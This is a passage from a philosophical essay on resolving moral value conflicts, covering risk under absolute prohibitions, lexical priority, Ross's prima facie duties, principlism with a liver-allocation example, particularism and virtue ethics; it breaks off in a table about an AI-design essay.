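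Another answer is that only certainty counts. But people are almost never certain of such things, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.

The remaining answer is to set a threshold, for instance by ruling out any act with more than a 5% chance of violating the prohibition. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so you may not shoot both.

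This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't cover acts that are dangerous only in combination, as when cutting either wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. It does cover the skiers, because shooting one has no effect on what happens if you shoot the other. If we instead judge each shot separately, it would be permissible to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one well-aimed bullet, which is hard to believe.

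One could instead apply the threshold to everything an agent does. Suppose each person a court convicts has a 0.1% chance of being innocent. With the 52nd conviction, the chance that the court has punished at least one innocent person passes 5%, and the court would have to stop convicting people. If each juror counted only the risks of their own past verdicts, jurors who had served before would need stronger evidence than new ones. Huemer reasonably concludes that standards of proof cannot work this way.

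### Attempts to keep prohibitions absolute

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith. According to the encyclopedia, they apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. Each skier faces only a 4% risk of dying unjustly, so you may shoot both. Huemer objects with a case in which the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a just war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, with its million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule implausibly forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, which is certain to kill a million people.

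Other deontologists prohibit only intentional harm to the innocent, since people might at least be certain of their own intentions. Huemer replies with the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government into surrender. The pilot intends to kill the inhabitants but does not care whether they are innocent. The prohibition must surely apply to him, so it has to depend on how likely his victims are to be innocent. Deontologists must then say, once again, how much risk is too much.

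If some risks are morally insignificant, we could ignore very small chances altogether. Martin Smith explains that what we ignore would then depend on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a chance below 1 in 5 million. Your friend has a headache, and you have 10 million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if you count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, and you may ignore all ten. If you count every pill separately, you must ignore every outcome, because each is equally unlikely.

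Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, which are those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy would need one, such as failed brakes, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not. So you may drive to the pharmacy for your friend, but you may not give them a pill from the pile. This avoids the difficulty about counting, but it can favour the more dangerous act. It forbids handing over a pill even when only one in a billion is poisoned and the drive is more likely to kill someone. Smith also admits that an abnormal outcome can be highly probable, and he is troubled that his theory might let people ignore it.

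Barrington proposes rounding the expected severity of a violation instead of ignoring small probabilities. Suppose that killing one person counts as −1 and that the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 4% chance of killing one person comes to −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the agent may then consider the benefits. A 4% chance of killing a thousand people comes to −40, so the prohibition still applies. Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. Risks of 30% and 30.1% both round to −0.3, so the agent may take the slightly greater risk if it would do far more good.

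But for a single death, rounding to the nearest tenth amounts to a 5% threshold, so the skiers case raises the same problem as before. Each shot rounds to zero, but together they come to −0.08, which rounds to −0.1. In a footnote, Barrington discusses a similar problem, in which someone splits one killing into many acts, each with a small chance of causing the death, and suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk. Whether an act is permissible would then depend on what the agent has done before, which was the difficulty with the jurors.

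Barrington accepts another strange result, that someone unsure of the facts should sometimes do something that would be wrong if he knew them, whatever they turned out to be. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. If it is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew that the chamber was loaded, he should not pull the trigger, and if he knew that it was empty, he should not frighten Amber for nothing. But since he does not know, he should pull the trigger if a 1% risk rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake.

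This violates the sure-thing principle, which implies that if you should refrain however an unknown fact turns out, you should also refrain while you don't know it. Barrington explains this by saying that Ronnie's uncertainty frees him from the prohibition while leaving a chance that many lives depend on the shot. The verdict is then intelligible but still uncomfortable, because Ronnie is supposed to fire even though he knows that a bystander who could see into the chamber would tell him not to, whatever it contained.

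*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends a more modest rule for choices under uncertainty. It rejects an option only if some alternative offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. If violating a prohibition is infinitely bad, an agent who follows this rule will never run a greater risk of violating it for no benefit. But unless the agent is also uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains, the prohibition offers little protection. The rule permits shooting a skier who is 99% likely to be innocent, because the shot might still save ten people and turn out well.

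### What "safety first" commits an agent to

An agent can avoid Ronnie's predicament by applying the strict order to every risk, however small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what this involves for lexicographic decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent, typically a computer program, that takes a series of actions and ranks their results lexically. The paper keeps all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who satisfies the remaining axioms ranks lotteries by lists of numbers, which it compares in order.

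The paper adds an axiom called Safety First, which expresses Huemer's first answer. Under this axiom, some unsafe outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery with none. The agent must choose the option with the lowest probability of the unsafe outcome, and may consider other benefits only if the probabilities are exactly equal.

Suppose the liver agency treats giving a patient an infected liver as the unsafe outcome. If one policy has a 1 in a million chance of this and another has a 2 in a million chance, the agency must adopt the first, even if the second would save fifty more lives. Transplanting no livers at all would rank higher still, because it carries no risk of giving a patient an infected liver.

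The paper's model also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so an agency that was certain to infect one patient would have no reason to avoid infecting a second. Longer lists of numbers could correct this by distinguishing one infection from two. For a series of actions, the paper adds an axiom of memorylessness: past events do not change how the agent ranks future ones. This rules out Barrington's remedy of rounding more finely after earlier risks, because the agent would have to keep a record of those risks.

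An advantage of strict ranking is that, under some technical assumptions, a single fixed policy is best from every starting point. This is not always true for an agent that pursues benefits within a set limit on risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Prohibitions that lapse

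Threshold deontologists give up the claim that prohibitions are absolute and hold that a prohibition applies only until enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a constraint against killing an innocent person that gives way when the killing would save at least 1,000 others. On the simplest version, you may not kill one person to save 999, but the killing becomes permissible if you first lure one more person into the same danger. It is hard to see why adding to the number in danger should make a killing permissible.

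A smoother version gives the prohibition a large but finite weight. Huemer recommends a theory of this kind, in which a 4% chance of violating a prohibition has 4% of the weight of a certain violation. Suppose that killing an innocent person counts as much as losing 100 lives. At a 4% risk, shooting one skier counts as much as losing 4 lives and saves 10, so you may do it. Shooting both counts as much as losing 8 and saves 20, whether you use one bullet or two. Because the expected losses add up, if each shot is permissible alone, taking both is permissible too.

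This solves the problem of risk better than any attempt to keep prohibitions absolute. But the weight of 100 is a trade-off rate between killing people and failing to save them. With a weight of 1,000, each shot would be equivalent to losing 40 lives, and you would not be permitted to shoot either skier. Threshold deontologists must therefore defend a specific number, which lexical priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

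A single scale can also keep a prohibition absolute under certainty if the value of saving lives has a ceiling. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, but enough of them could justify a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person. However, the ceiling means that saving each further person must eventually count for less, and it is hard to believe that rescuing a third person matters less because two others are already safe.

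### Conflicts within the top rank

Even when an agent knows all the facts, a strict order does not settle conflicts between considerations of the same rank. Rawls's first principle covers several liberties, which can conflict. If newspapers are free to report anything about a trial, for instance, the defendant may not get a fair hearing.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this problem in 1973. Rawls had called for the most extensive total system of equal liberties, and Hart objected that we often cannot settle a conflict between liberties by asking which solution produces more liberty. For example, rules of debate restrict when people may speak, but they let people hear each other and discuss things properly. Anyone who judges such rules worth having relies on a view about what free speech is for.

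Rawls took the criticism seriously and revised the text considerably for a German edition in 1975, as he explains in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999). In a 1981 lecture he went further, replacing the most extensive system with "a fully adequate scheme" of equal basic liberties, while keeping their priority over other goods. He proposed assessing each liberty's importance by how much it helps citizens develop and exercise a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. This test is more useful than measuring the amount of liberty, but it still requires judgement. A court deciding between a newspaper and a defendant would have to weigh one liberty against another, and the priority of liberty over wealth would not help it.

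### Disagreement about the order

Hart also doubted that everyone had reason to accept Rawls's order. Rawls had argued that people would choose it if they did not know what position they would occupy in society and wanted to guard against the worst. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, Hart replied by comparing the worst positions with and without this order. Without it, the worst-off person is someone who longs to exercise political liberties that society has given up for greater wealth. With it, the worst-off person is someone poor who would gladly give up those liberties to become more prosperous. People who did not know whether they would care more about political liberties or wealth could not tell which position was worse.

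In the 1981 lecture, Rawls relied instead on the idea that citizens are free and equal persons who have a sense of justice and can form and revise their own view of a good life. Anyone who accepts this idea has a reason to put the basic liberties first. But Hart's poor person might accept it and still ask why a small extension of political liberty should outweigh any increase in prosperity.

Disagreement about a strict order can also make it harder to agree on a policy than disagreement about a rate does. Officials who favour different rates can still choose the same policy, as the two who both preferred B to A did. An official who puts lives first and one who puts access first will agree only when one policy is at least as good as the other on both values. They would disagree even about B and C, because the second would give up 36 lives a year to reduce the gap by one point.

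## Several basic duties with no fixed ranking

Those two officials could agree that B is better than C if neither insisted that one value always comes first. Rule pluralism, the view that there are several basic duties and that none always overrides the others, lets them do this. Its best-known statement is W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). The philosopher A. C. Ewing, whom Skelton (2024) quotes in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, thought Ross had made one of the century's most important discoveries in moral philosophy.

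### Ross's prima facie duties

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could prevent a serious accident. Most people think you should break the appointment. On Ross's reading, Kant could not agree, because he held that the duty to keep promises allows no exception for the sake of relieving distress. G. E. Moore could agree, because he thought the only duty was to produce as much good as possible. Ross also agreed, but he thought you have two duties here, and that in these circumstances preventing the accident is "more of a duty" than keeping the appointment.

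Ross used a numerical example to argue against Moore. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would give him 1,000 units of good, breaking it would give someone else 1,001, and the other consequences are equally good. Moore's view implies that you ought to break the promise, but Ross thought only a much larger difference could justify doing so. Utilitarians may reply that the other consequences are never equal, because each broken promise makes people trust promises a little less. Ross answered that we can always increase the benefit of breaking the promise until it just exceeds that loss too, and the promise still seems binding. He also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect anyone's later trust in promises, but Ross thought the man should still keep it.

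A utilitarian can dismiss these reactions as mistaken. Ross replied that moral convictions that survive reflection are the evidence a theory has to fit, much as a scientific theory has to fit what people observe. He drew up this list of duties from them:

- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make when they enter a conversation.
- **Reparation:** making up for one's own wrongful acts.
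- **Gratitude:** returning services that others have done.
- **Justice:** seeing that people's happiness is in proportion to their merit.
- **Beneficence:** making other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
- **Self-improvement:** increasing one's own virtue or intelligence.
- **Non-maleficence:** not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete. He called the duties on it prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it the agent's actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. Ross apologised for the name because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he meant a real feature of the act. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent".

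Ross compared these duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls on a body even when other forces keep it from falling, and how the body moves depends on all of them together. Similarly, breaking the appointment tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, and right because it prevents an accident. Whether it is actually right depends on all its morally relevant features. He concluded that right acts are those with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

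This explains how you can still owe your friend something after doing the right thing. Ross said you will feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to your friend somehow. His duty of reparation arises only from wrongful acts, so this obligation must come from the promise, which gave your friend a claim on you that the accident did not cancel. Similarly, if the liver agency had promised the worst-served region equal access and then adopted policy A, it would owe patients there an explanation and perhaps compensation, even if A was the right policy.

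### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

Ross thought the principles on his list were self-evident to anyone who was mature enough and considered them carefully. He believed people learn about promises much as they learn arithmetic. They learn that two matches and two matches make four, find the same with balls on a wire, and eventually see that two and two must make four. Similarly, they first see that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, and later that keeping any promise is.

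Ross thought agents should study the situation until they reach a considered opinion about which duty is most pressing, and added that "it is never more" than an opinion. In his view, verdicts about particular acts are neither self-evident nor deducible from the principles, just as a critic who finds some qualities of a poem beautiful and others not cannot work out from this how beautiful the whole poem is. For most conflicts he gave no general rule, and quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception".

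Ross argued that people who reflect are still more likely to do their duty than those who act on a whim, just as people who think about their own interests usually do better than those who don't. But people can often find out later whether a decision was good for them, whereas the agency could not tell from its results whether it had given equal access the right weight.

Ross did say that some duties are usually more stringent than others. For example, he thought that non-maleficence was more binding than beneficence and that we should not generally kill one person to keep another alive. These views guide the surgeon but not the liver agency, whose policies do not involve killing anyone.

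On Ross's theory, the agency may not face a conflict of duties. His duty of justice seems to support policy B, since patients in the worst-served region are no less deserving than others. But he argued that happiness in proportion to merit is itself a good, and that the duty to bring it about is part of the general duty to produce as much good as possible. When that general duty is the only one at stake, the right act is the one that produces the most good. The agency then has to decide whether four lives or a gap eight points smaller is the greater good, which is the question consequentialism left open. It would face two separate duties if it had made a promise to one of the regions, or if fairness were a further basic duty, which Ross's provisional list allows.

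### Four principles for medicine

Rule pluralism has had the most practical influence in medicine, through Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* describes the four principles of this approach, known as principlism: respecting the decisions of autonomous people, not causing harm, providing benefits, and distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. As in Ross's theory, each is a firm obligation that an agent may set aside only when a conflicting obligation overrides it.

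Beauchamp and Childress take their principles from the traditions of medicine and from what they call the common morality, which they believe all reasonable people share. They do not claim that these principles are self-evident, and they include some that medicine used to neglect. For example, in 1803 the physician Thomas Percival wrote that a patient loses the right to a truthful answer if the truth might be fatal, but doctors now give much more weight to a patient's right to know.

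Critics object that principlism lacks a theoretical foundation. Bernard Gert, K. Danner Clouser and Charles Culver developed this criticism most fully, and Annoni (2026) agrees that this lack is a structural limitation. But Annoni argues that a general account of common morality cannot provide a satisfactory medical ethics by itself, because doctors have duties that come with their profession. A foundation that explained why lives and fairness both matter would help the liver agency only if it also showed how to weigh them against each other.

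### Balancing

*Compassionate Principlism* quotes Beauchamp and Childress's definition of balancing as reasoning about which conflicting norms should prevail. They use balancing mainly for particular cases and specification mainly for developing policies. In their example of balancing, a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs emergency care. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could treat the patient. If the patient will probably die without her, she should stay.

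To make balancing less dependent on intuition, Beauchamp and Childress set conditions for infringing one norm in order to follow another. *Challenging Operations*, which offers an ethical framework for humanitarian aid workers, lists six of them:

1. There are good reasons to act on the overriding norm rather than the infringed one.
2. The infringement has a realistic prospect of achieving its aim.
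3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The agent minimises its bad effects.
6. The agent treats everyone affected impartially.

Suppose the liver agency proposes policy B, infringing the norm of saving as many lives as possible for the sake of fairness. B will certainly narrow the gap, no better policy is available, and the agency can do its best for the patients who lose out. But A meets the same conditions if the agency infringes fairness to save more lives. Objecting that A is not impartial between regions would only repeat the complaint that A is unfair. That leaves the first condition, which requires better reasons for one norm than for the other, but whether there are such reasons is what the agency was trying to find out.

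Tomlinson makes this objection in general terms in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*. He argues that most of the conditions show only that a conflict is unavoidable, not how to settle it. For instance, Beauchamp and Childress oppose compulsory HIV tests before marriage because they think voluntary testing and counselling protect people better. This is a good argument against the tests, but it doesn't require weighing protection against autonomy, because voluntary testing serves both. Tomlinson says that when Beauchamp and Childress do have to weigh one principle against another, they simply state a verdict.

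One of Tomlinson's examples is Larry McAfee, a paralysed man who depended on a ventilator and wanted it disconnected. Beauchamp and Childress endorsed a court's finding that McAfee's right to refuse treatment outweighed the state's interest in preserving life. They also say that overriding a patient's wishes becomes easier to justify as the threatened harm increases, and Tomlinson objects that they do not explain why this did not apply to McAfee. Tomlinson also mentions that McAfee changed his mind after disability groups offered him alternatives to living in institutions. Asking about alternatives may therefore remove the conflict, which can make it more useful than Tomlinson's argument suggests.

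Critics also worry that balancing could justify any verdict. Beauchamp answers that a judgement is not arbitrary as long as the agent stays within the demands of the principles, even when one principle overrides another. This rules out many decisions. The agency may not adopt A when it could have A+, which saves one more life with the same gap, and it may not choose B on the grounds that its director comes from the worst-served region. But both A and B are within the demands of the principles, so in a deep value conflict balancing can justify either of the disputed options.

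### Specifying fairness

Specification means making a norm more precise so that it fits a case and no longer clashes with another. The idea comes from Henry Richardson's *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, quotes Richardson's complaint that intuitive balancing suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Richardson also applies specification to the ends people pursue, but this section is about duties.

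Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. She must act in the interests of her present patients and produce knowledge that will help future ones. A hospital could specify these obligations by ruling that doctors may not use their own patients in research. If that would prevent valuable studies, the hospital could instead let doctors combine the roles, provided they tell patients about any conflict of interest. The second rule creates a new duty of disclosure.

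The liver agency could define fairness as a set minimum level of access for every region, then save as many lives as it can within that limit. Suppose that under policy A, 62% of waiting patients in the best-served region and 50% in the worst-served region receive a liver. Under policy B, the shares are 56% and 52%.

| Minimum share in every region | Policies that meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|
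| 50% | A and B | A, because it saves more lives |
| 51% | Only B | B |
| 55% | Neither | No verdict until the agency changes the minimum or finds another policy |

The agency has now made several decisions about values. It has decided that fairness concerns the chances of patients in the worst-served region, and no longer the gap between regions. No number of lives saved can justify going below the minimum, and no further gain in equality above it can justify losing a life. The agency has also chosen the level of the minimum, and moving it from 50% to 51% changes the policy. Furlan mentions the bioethicist Robert Veatch's objection that specifying principles amounts to ranking them strictly within a limited area, which is largely what the agency has done.

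The minimum may not count as a specification. Furlan reports that Richardson sets three conditions for one norm to specify another. If we read both norms as having no exceptions, whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original. The new norm must add substantive detail, such as when, how or for whom to act, and the detail must be relevant to the original. A 50% minimum fails the first condition as a specification of equal access, because a policy that gives livers to 90% of patients in one region and 50% in another meets the minimum without giving patients the same chance wherever they live. The minimum could specify a vaguer norm, such as "treat patients fairly wherever they live", but only if reaching the minimum is enough for fairness.

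Richardson's first condition also limits which conflicts specification can remove. Under that condition, any act that satisfies a specified norm also satisfies the original, read as having no exceptions. So if no available act satisfies both original norms on that reading, none satisfies a specification of each. Specification can therefore remove a conflict only if the original norms are vague enough for some available act to satisfy both. Otherwise the agency has to replace or weaken one of them. *Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025) likewise describes Richardson's method as useful for clarifying apparent tensions but less effective in hard cases. Furlan adds that Richardson cannot consistently say both that a specified norm preserves the original and that it changes its content.

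Beauchamp accepts that specification involves invention. He thinks people build up moral standards over time through agreements and decisions, and that a new specification is acceptable if it makes their norms support one another better. A public agency could reasonably work this way. Officials who disagree about how much fairness matters might still agree on a minimum, and patients could check whether the agency kept to it. Testing a minimum against other norms would rule out one so high that dozens of people would die as a result, but it is unlikely to show that a minimum of 51% is better than one of 50%. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that balancing and specification both need a theory of human goods, which principlism lacks. Such a theory might explain why access matters, but if it recognised several goods, the agency would still have to weigh them.

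### An unconnected heap of duties

Another objection is that Ross lists unrelated duties without explaining why he includes some and not others. David McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) replies that Ross uses a few basic duties to explain many ordinary ones. For example, citizens should usually obey the law because they owe their country gratitude for its benefits, have implicitly promised to obey by living there, and do good by obeying. Obeying a very bad government may do no good, which would weaken the duty.

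Philosophers can therefore argue for removing a duty from the list by showing that it derives from others, or for adding one by showing that it does not. Ross merged self-improvement and justice with beneficence, which left five basic duties. McNaughton points out that Euclid's geometry also has five basic axioms, and nobody calls it unsystematic for that reason.

This is a good answer to the charge that the list is arbitrary, but it does not show that the list can guide a choice. Ross himself noted that his duties often conflict, while Euclid's axioms never do. An act can have one feature that tends to make it right and another that tends to make it wrong, but a triangle cannot have one feature that tends to make two of its angles equal and another that tends to make them unequal.

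### Rawls's objection

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls used "intuitionism" for any theory that has several basic principles and no priority rules for cases where they conflict. He considered such theories incomplete because they leave people to weigh the principles by intuition, but he did not think this made them false or irrational. He tried to reduce this reliance on intuition with priority rules of his own.

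Ross had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that his opponents have the same problem. Consequentialists who must choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also have to rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to anyone who recognises several goods, but not to a classic utilitarian, who recognises only pleasure. It also supports the original argument, since it implies that neither theory supplies the weights. Rawls did not eliminate judgement either, because his followers still have to weigh one basic liberty against another.

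McNaughton thinks Ross offers more guidance than critics realise. The strength of the duty of beneficence depends on how much more good one option would produce. If another duty opposes it, the extra good must be large enough to outweigh that duty. When two options would produce equal good, the other duty determines which is right. This explains, without any general ranking of duties, why it is wrong to kill one person to save one other.

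Ross may also have meant that some duties are weightier by nature, so that no amount of good could justify breaking a very solemn promise. McNaughton finds this implausible for promises but more plausible for serious harms, such as killing an innocent child. A rule pluralist could then accept a near-absolute prohibition, but would also have to say how much risk of violating it is acceptable.

### Disagreement between competent judges

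If the decision depends on perception, two people may study the same case equally carefully and perceive different things. Ross relied on the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", but the liver agency's officials may all be thoughtful and well educated. If they disagree about which policy is right, his theory implies that at least one side is wrong. It does not identify which, and neither side can prove its case by arguing from the principles.

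McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* acknowledges this difficulty but argues that the main rivals either share it or avoid it only by accepting unacceptable conclusions. Kant's absolute duties give clear answers, but they forbid lying even to save a life. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he admits that applying them takes judgement. In the liver case, a patient who would die under B and a patient with a lower chance under A both have reason to complain, and someone has to judge which complaint is stronger.

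Childress and Beauchamp can point to wide agreement on their principles, and in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) they defend the common morality against critics who deny that it exists. But *Toward a Global Bioethics* explains that principlism also takes more detailed content from particular moralities, such as religious traditions and professional codes. Two countries can therefore share all four principles and still specify fairness differently. Beauchamp allows people to settle a conflict by appealing to a procedure or an authority, but if the agency took a vote, each official would still have to decide how to vote.

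### Dancy's particularism

Ross assumed that if a basic feature counts in favour of one act, it counts in favour of every act that has it, even when other features outweigh it. Jonathan Dancy disagrees. His view, called particularism, is that the same feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. He gives the example of children's games in which lying is part of the fun. He argues that in such a game, the fact that a statement is a lie is no reason against making it, and can even be a reason for making it, since a player may have to lie to play properly.

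If he is right, the principle that lying always counts against an act is false. We could add an exception for games, but we might then need others, and particularists doubt that we could ever complete the list. Furlan defends the related claim that no finite description in non-moral terms could cover everything that makes acts kind. If so, we might keep improving a norm by specifying it further and never complete it.

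The liver agency can test its rule about access in this way by imagining that it ended transplants, which would eliminate the gap between regions. Ross's followers could say that closing the gap still counts in favour of the decision, although the deaths far outweigh it. A particularist could say that closing the gap is no reason at all for the decision when nobody's chances improve. The particularist's answer seems more natural here, but a rule pluralist could accept it by restating the duty to cover only reductions in the gap that help somebody.

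The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an argument for principles: good judges can tell from an act's ordinary features whether it is right, so they must have at least an implicit grasp of regularities that connect those features with rightness. McNaughton and Rawling give the particularist's reply that we discover exceptions to a principle by noticing cases where it gives the wrong answer, so we must be able to judge those cases without it. This shows that we do not need to consult a principle each time, but it leaves open whether our judgements follow a pattern that we cannot yet state.

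McNaughton and Rawling take a middle position. They agree with Dancy about lying, and they think a promise to carry out a contract killing gives no reason to do it. But they hold that features such as justice and loyalty always count in an act's favour. This keeps some of Ross's principles but makes them harder to apply, because officials who agree that justice always matters may still disagree about which policy is just.

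Dancy's claim does not change which option each reason supports in the agency's choice, since everyone there agrees that lives favour A and access favours B. It does make precedents less reliable, because the weight the agency gave to access in its kidney programme may not be right for livers. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, makes a similar point about AI systems that learn how much weight to give each moral perspective. If further thought changes how we understand a case, the weights learned from earlier cases may no longer apply.

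### Does judgement complete the theory?

Rule pluralists can reject the original argument's premise that deontology guides action only by telling people to follow rules. On Ross's view, people follow the rules as far as they can and then use judgement. If there is a correct balance between lives and access, an official with good judgement might perceive it without a stated trade-off rate or order of priority. She could then choose well, but she couldn't show colleagues who disagreed that her perception was better than theirs.

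If there is no correct way to balance the duties, Ross's account of right action has the same difficulty as consequentialism. Neither policy would have the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, so by his definition neither would be right. He could instead permit any act that no alternative beats, as a consequentialist could, but that would permit both policies.

For a deep value conflict, then, rule pluralism mostly restates the problem in a more organized form. This is still useful, because it identifies which considerations matter, requires the agency to look for alternatives before infringing a duty, and explains what the agency may owe to the patients who lose out. Specification can go further and produce a verdict, but only because the agency has made a choice that its duties don't determine.

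## Practical wisdom and choosing by commitment

If the liver agency's duties leave the choice open, it may have to rely on the people who make the choice. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle think that someone with practical wisdom can often discover what to do in a case that no rule settles. Ruth Chang thinks that people can sometimes help to make the answer, because committing themselves to an option can create a reason to take it.

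### Knowledge that nobody can write down

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows, a claim philosophers call the uncodifiability of virtue. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, because she notices what it requires and not from blind instinct. McDowell counts this sensitivity as knowledge. It must include knowing when gentleness would be wrong. A teacher who raises one pupil's mark to spare his feelings is unfair to the rest of the class, so she has misjudged what kindness requires. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others, and that they are all parts of a single ability to recognise what a situation demands.

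McDowell expects that if someone tried to put this ability into a code, however carefully, cases would turn up in which applying the code mechanically seemed wrong. The code may never have captured what its drafter thought, so such cases need not mean that she had changed her mind. Like Aristotle, McDowell holds that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part.

McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that judging case by case, without a formula, is merely reacting and not reasoning. A pupil learning to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Repeating the rule will not help if he misunderstands the repetition too. Our confidence that 1,002 comes next depends partly on training and responses that we share with other people. If this is true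 even of arithmetic, the lack of a formula does not show that moral judgement is irrational.

McDowell's reply meets the objection, but almost everyone who learns to add agrees on 1,002, whereas careful officials can disagree about the livers. According to *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on McDowell, such disagreements tend to end with one side complaining, "You just don't see it." If moral reasoning always consisted of deducing verdicts from principles, people would get stuck only because they weren't clever enough to apply the principles. If some cases are hard for a deeper reason, this view of moral reasoning is wrong. But the officials could reject it and still not know which of them sees correctly.

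### Perceiving what matters

In the 1970s, David Wiggins called this kind of seeing situational appreciation. In his view, a person with practical wisdom brings as many relevant concerns to a decision as its importance warrants. Martha Nussbaum's *Love's Knowledge* (1990) takes up Aristotle's image of the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. She thinks that rules are useful summaries of good judgements, especially for people who are short of time or likely to be biased, but that they should give way when a case has features the people who made them did not foresee. She also thinks that emotions are part of perception, because someone who acknowledges a friend's death without feeling anything has not fully taken it in.

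A wise friend of Sartre's student might therefore notice things the student had missed. Perhaps he mainly wants revenge for his brother and is calling it patriotism, or perhaps his mother would be ashamed if he stayed for her sake. Noticing either could settle the matter. The liver case leaves less room for this, because the agency already knows everything relevant about its two policies. The only thing left to perceive is how much the four lives and the eight points matter.

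In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang describes philosophers who turn to practical wisdom because they think options without a common scale cannot be compared. But options can be ranked without such a scale, so a wise official might be comparing the two liver policies after all. If so, practical wisdom is a way of comparing options, and it can fail if they are not comparable.

### When virtuous people choose differently

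Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) holds that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Hursthouse admits that this does not always yield one answer, because some dilemmas are irresolvable, meaning that no moral grounds favour one option over the other. In one of her examples, a woman must decide whether doctors should keep her unconscious mother alive for another year by extraordinary means or stop treatment now. Two virtuous people might choose differently, and Hursthouse thinks both would have acted well.

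Hursthouse also describes tragic dilemmas, which mar the life of even a virtuous person who faces them. Sophie's choice between her children is plausibly one. Hursthouse can say that a virtuous person would make such a choice with anguish, and that someone who made it lightly would be acting badly even if she saved the same child.

This is more realistic than claiming that wisdom always finds a single answer. It also means that the agency might act well whichever policy it adopted. Brink's view, that the agency must satisfy one obligation or the other, has the same implication. But if two virtuous people with the same moral grounds choose differently, something other than those grounds must explain the difference.

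### Following practices instead of pursuing goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay about how to design AI systems, argues that rational people align their actions with practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than directing them at final goals. A practice in this sense is a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources in which acting well tends to make further good action possible. The essay relies on the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics as building on earlier achievements and encouraging later ones. Mathematicians who care about mathematics try to advance it by doing it well.

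The essay applies the same pattern to moral virtues, with the formula "promote *x* *x*-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty tries to make herself and others more honest by honest means. The Gradient turns this into a rule for choosing between acts. Each act gets a score for how honest it is, plus a score for how much honesty it makes likely in the agent's future actions. Both scores are capped, and the second has a lower maximum.

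Suppose the two maximums are 10 and 4, and a journalist wants a post in which she could spend decades reporting honestly. These are her options:

| Option | Honesty of the act | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent qualifications to get the post | 1 | 4 | 5 |
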